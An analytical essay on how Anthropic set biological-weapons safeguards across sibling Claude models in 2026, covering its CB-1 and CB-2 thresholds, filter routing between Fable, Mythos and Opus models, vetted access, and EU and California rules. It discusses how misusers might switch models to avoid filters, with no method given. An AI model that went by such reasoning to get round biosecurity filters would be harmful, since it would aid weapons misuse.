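Anthropic's practice had changed before its policy did. It released Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, both under ASL-3. In its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its models and their safety tests, Anthropic (2026) explained that Sonnet 4.6 had received only a preliminary assessment because it did not advance the frontier. Sonnet 4.6 scored at or below Opus 4.6 on the automated tests, and Anthropic gave it the same safeguard level.

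This reversed the approach of May 2025. Anthropic now gave the weaker sibling the stronger one's safeguards without first establishing that it needed them.

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy followed on 24 February 2026. The first model Anthropic assessed under it was Claude Mythos Preview, in April. For chemical and biological weapons, the company now uses two threat models:

- **CB-1** covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
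- **CB-2** covers models that can significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert support to create and deploy weapons whose damage could far exceed that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

In its shorter descriptions, Anthropic associates CB-1 with known weapons and CB-2 with new ones. CB-1 covers the same kind of attacker as the old CBRN-3 threshold but leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons.

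The policy also shifted the main analysis from individual models to Anthropic's models as a group, which the company now covers in regular risk reports. When Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publicly explain how that model changes the analysis. A weaker sibling doesn't trigger this requirement, though Anthropic has continued to publish system cards and biological test results for its smaller models.

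Applying CB-1 safeguards across the range makes sibling models much easier to assess. If the strongest model is below a threshold, a weaker one should be too. Anthropic could not use that argument for Sonnet 4, because Opus 4 might have been above the threshold. It now treats its new models as having CB-1 capabilities, so it only has to rule out CB-2, and it has concluded that even its strongest models are below the CB-2 threshold.

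This reasoning assumes that a weaker model overall is also weaker at each dangerous skill, which is not always true. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, did better than both Opus 5 and the much larger Mythos 5.1 on part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic found that Haiku struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so the exception probably didn't matter. But only testing the small model could have revealed the exception.

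More than a year after the Claude 4 launch, Anthropic was still not fully confident that any of its models had crossed the CB-1 threshold, but it no longer used that uncertainty as a reason to give sibling models different safeguard levels.

### Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5

By autumn 2026, the difference between Anthropic's siblings was in how much biology the filters covered.

| Model | Released | Biological safeguards |
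|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Filters for CB-1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Same as Opus 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Same as Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Broader, with limits on some biology research |

The narrower safeguards aim to stop people from getting help with known weapons. The broader ones also restrict dual-use research.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are close in general ability. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 169.12. Sonnet 5.5 also scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to CB-1. If Anthropic had used either measure to decide how broad the filters should be, the two models would probably have the same filters.

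Anthropic separated the models by their ability to help develop new weapons. It estimated that Sonnet 5.5's ability was similar to or below Opus 5's and "well below" Opus 5.5's, because Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1, which already had a version with the broader safeguards.

A gap like this can easily disappear in a general index. In an earlier test of designing new proteins, Opus 5 scored 42.4% and Sonnet 5 scored 20.2%, although the two were much closer at ranking existing designs (48.0% and 41.3%).

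Anthropic has described Sonnet 5.5 somewhat inconsistently. In its summary for Sonnet 5.5, it rated the model's ability to help with new biological weapons as level with that of Opus 5 or lower. But in its summary for Haiku 5.5, it placed Haiku 5.5 below Opus 5 on this ability and "well below" Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5 and belongs with the models that have broader safeguards. The difference may only be loose wording, but this ability determines which filters Sonnet 5.5 gets.

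Opus 5.5 has the broader safeguards even though Anthropic concluded that it does not reach CB-2. Expert red-teamers found that it had trouble producing new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. As with Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic added protection without first showing that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

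A misuser can still switch from Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, but gains less than someone who switched from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4. Sonnet 5.5 has its own filters against help with known weapons, so switching avoids only the restriction on dual-use research, and Anthropic considers Sonnet 5.5 much worse at that research. The new split is therefore easier to defend than the old one, provided Anthropic's estimate of Sonnet 5.5's ability is right.

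### One model under two names

Anthropic has also begun to release the same model with different safeguards for different people. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and described them in their system card as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had additional filters for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a few trusted partners.

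The Fable 5 launch is the clearest evidence so far that a difference in safeguards can keep a release from being delayed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had been this direct about the 2025 launches.

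Anthropic put a very broad filter on its strongest general model and sent the blocked questions to a weaker one, which was almost the opposite of the method used for Sonnet 4. Programmers and other users outside biology got the new model on time, while biologists mostly got answers from an Opus model.

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a narrower filter that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Most of the improvement was in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

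The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same price for both, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. They differ as follows:

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Paid Claude plans; developers | Organisations that pass a verification programme |
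| Biology safeguards | Strong filters; many flagged questions go to Opus 5 | More permissive |
| Intended use | General technical work | Approved work in biomedical research or cybersecurity |

According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications switch to Opus 5 automatically, while developers have to set up the switch themselves. Anthropic sends biology questions to Opus 5 even though the newer Opus 5.5 is available, presumably because Opus 5 is less able to help with dangerous research. Opus 5 thus does for Fable what Sonnet 4 did for Sonnet 4.5. Unlike Sonnet 4, however, Opus 5 has its own biological filters, so a dangerous request that Fable blocks has to get past a second set.

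The life sciences verification programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic has therefore adopted much of the approach it could have taken in 2025, which was to filter every sibling model and relax the filters for people it has vetted. A vetted virologist no longer has to use a weaker model to avoid the filters.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the system card, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what score would have changed it. The results were rising. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work people submitted using Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

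Mowshowitz doubted that this kind of testing would reveal a decisive advance before it happened.

### How the law treats related models

In 2025, companies relied almost entirely on their own policies when deciding to give sibling models different safeguards. Lawmakers have since added some requirements, but none that companies protect sibling models equally.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Both Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. Its safety and security chapter lets a developer do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and must not create materially different risks. The developer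 must also know of no difference in capabilities or safeguards that would likely increase the risk.

A small sibling could fit this category fairly easily if it had the same filters as the larger model. Without them, being weaker would not be enough, because the missing filters are a relevant difference. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had trouble using Opus 4 as the reference for Sonnet 4, which lacked its filters. Sonnet 3.7 had the same safeguards as Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4 had scored higher in the uplift trial and on the virology tasks.

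California's SB 53, which the governor signed on the day Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A small sibling trained separately can therefore fall below the threshold while the larger model exceeds it. A sibling made by further training the larger model also exceeds it, because the original computing counts too.

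SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment in the report, and must also publish and follow a safety framework. A company covered by the law can still put different filters on sibling models, but if its framework sets conditions for doing so, violating them can now lead to a civil penalty.
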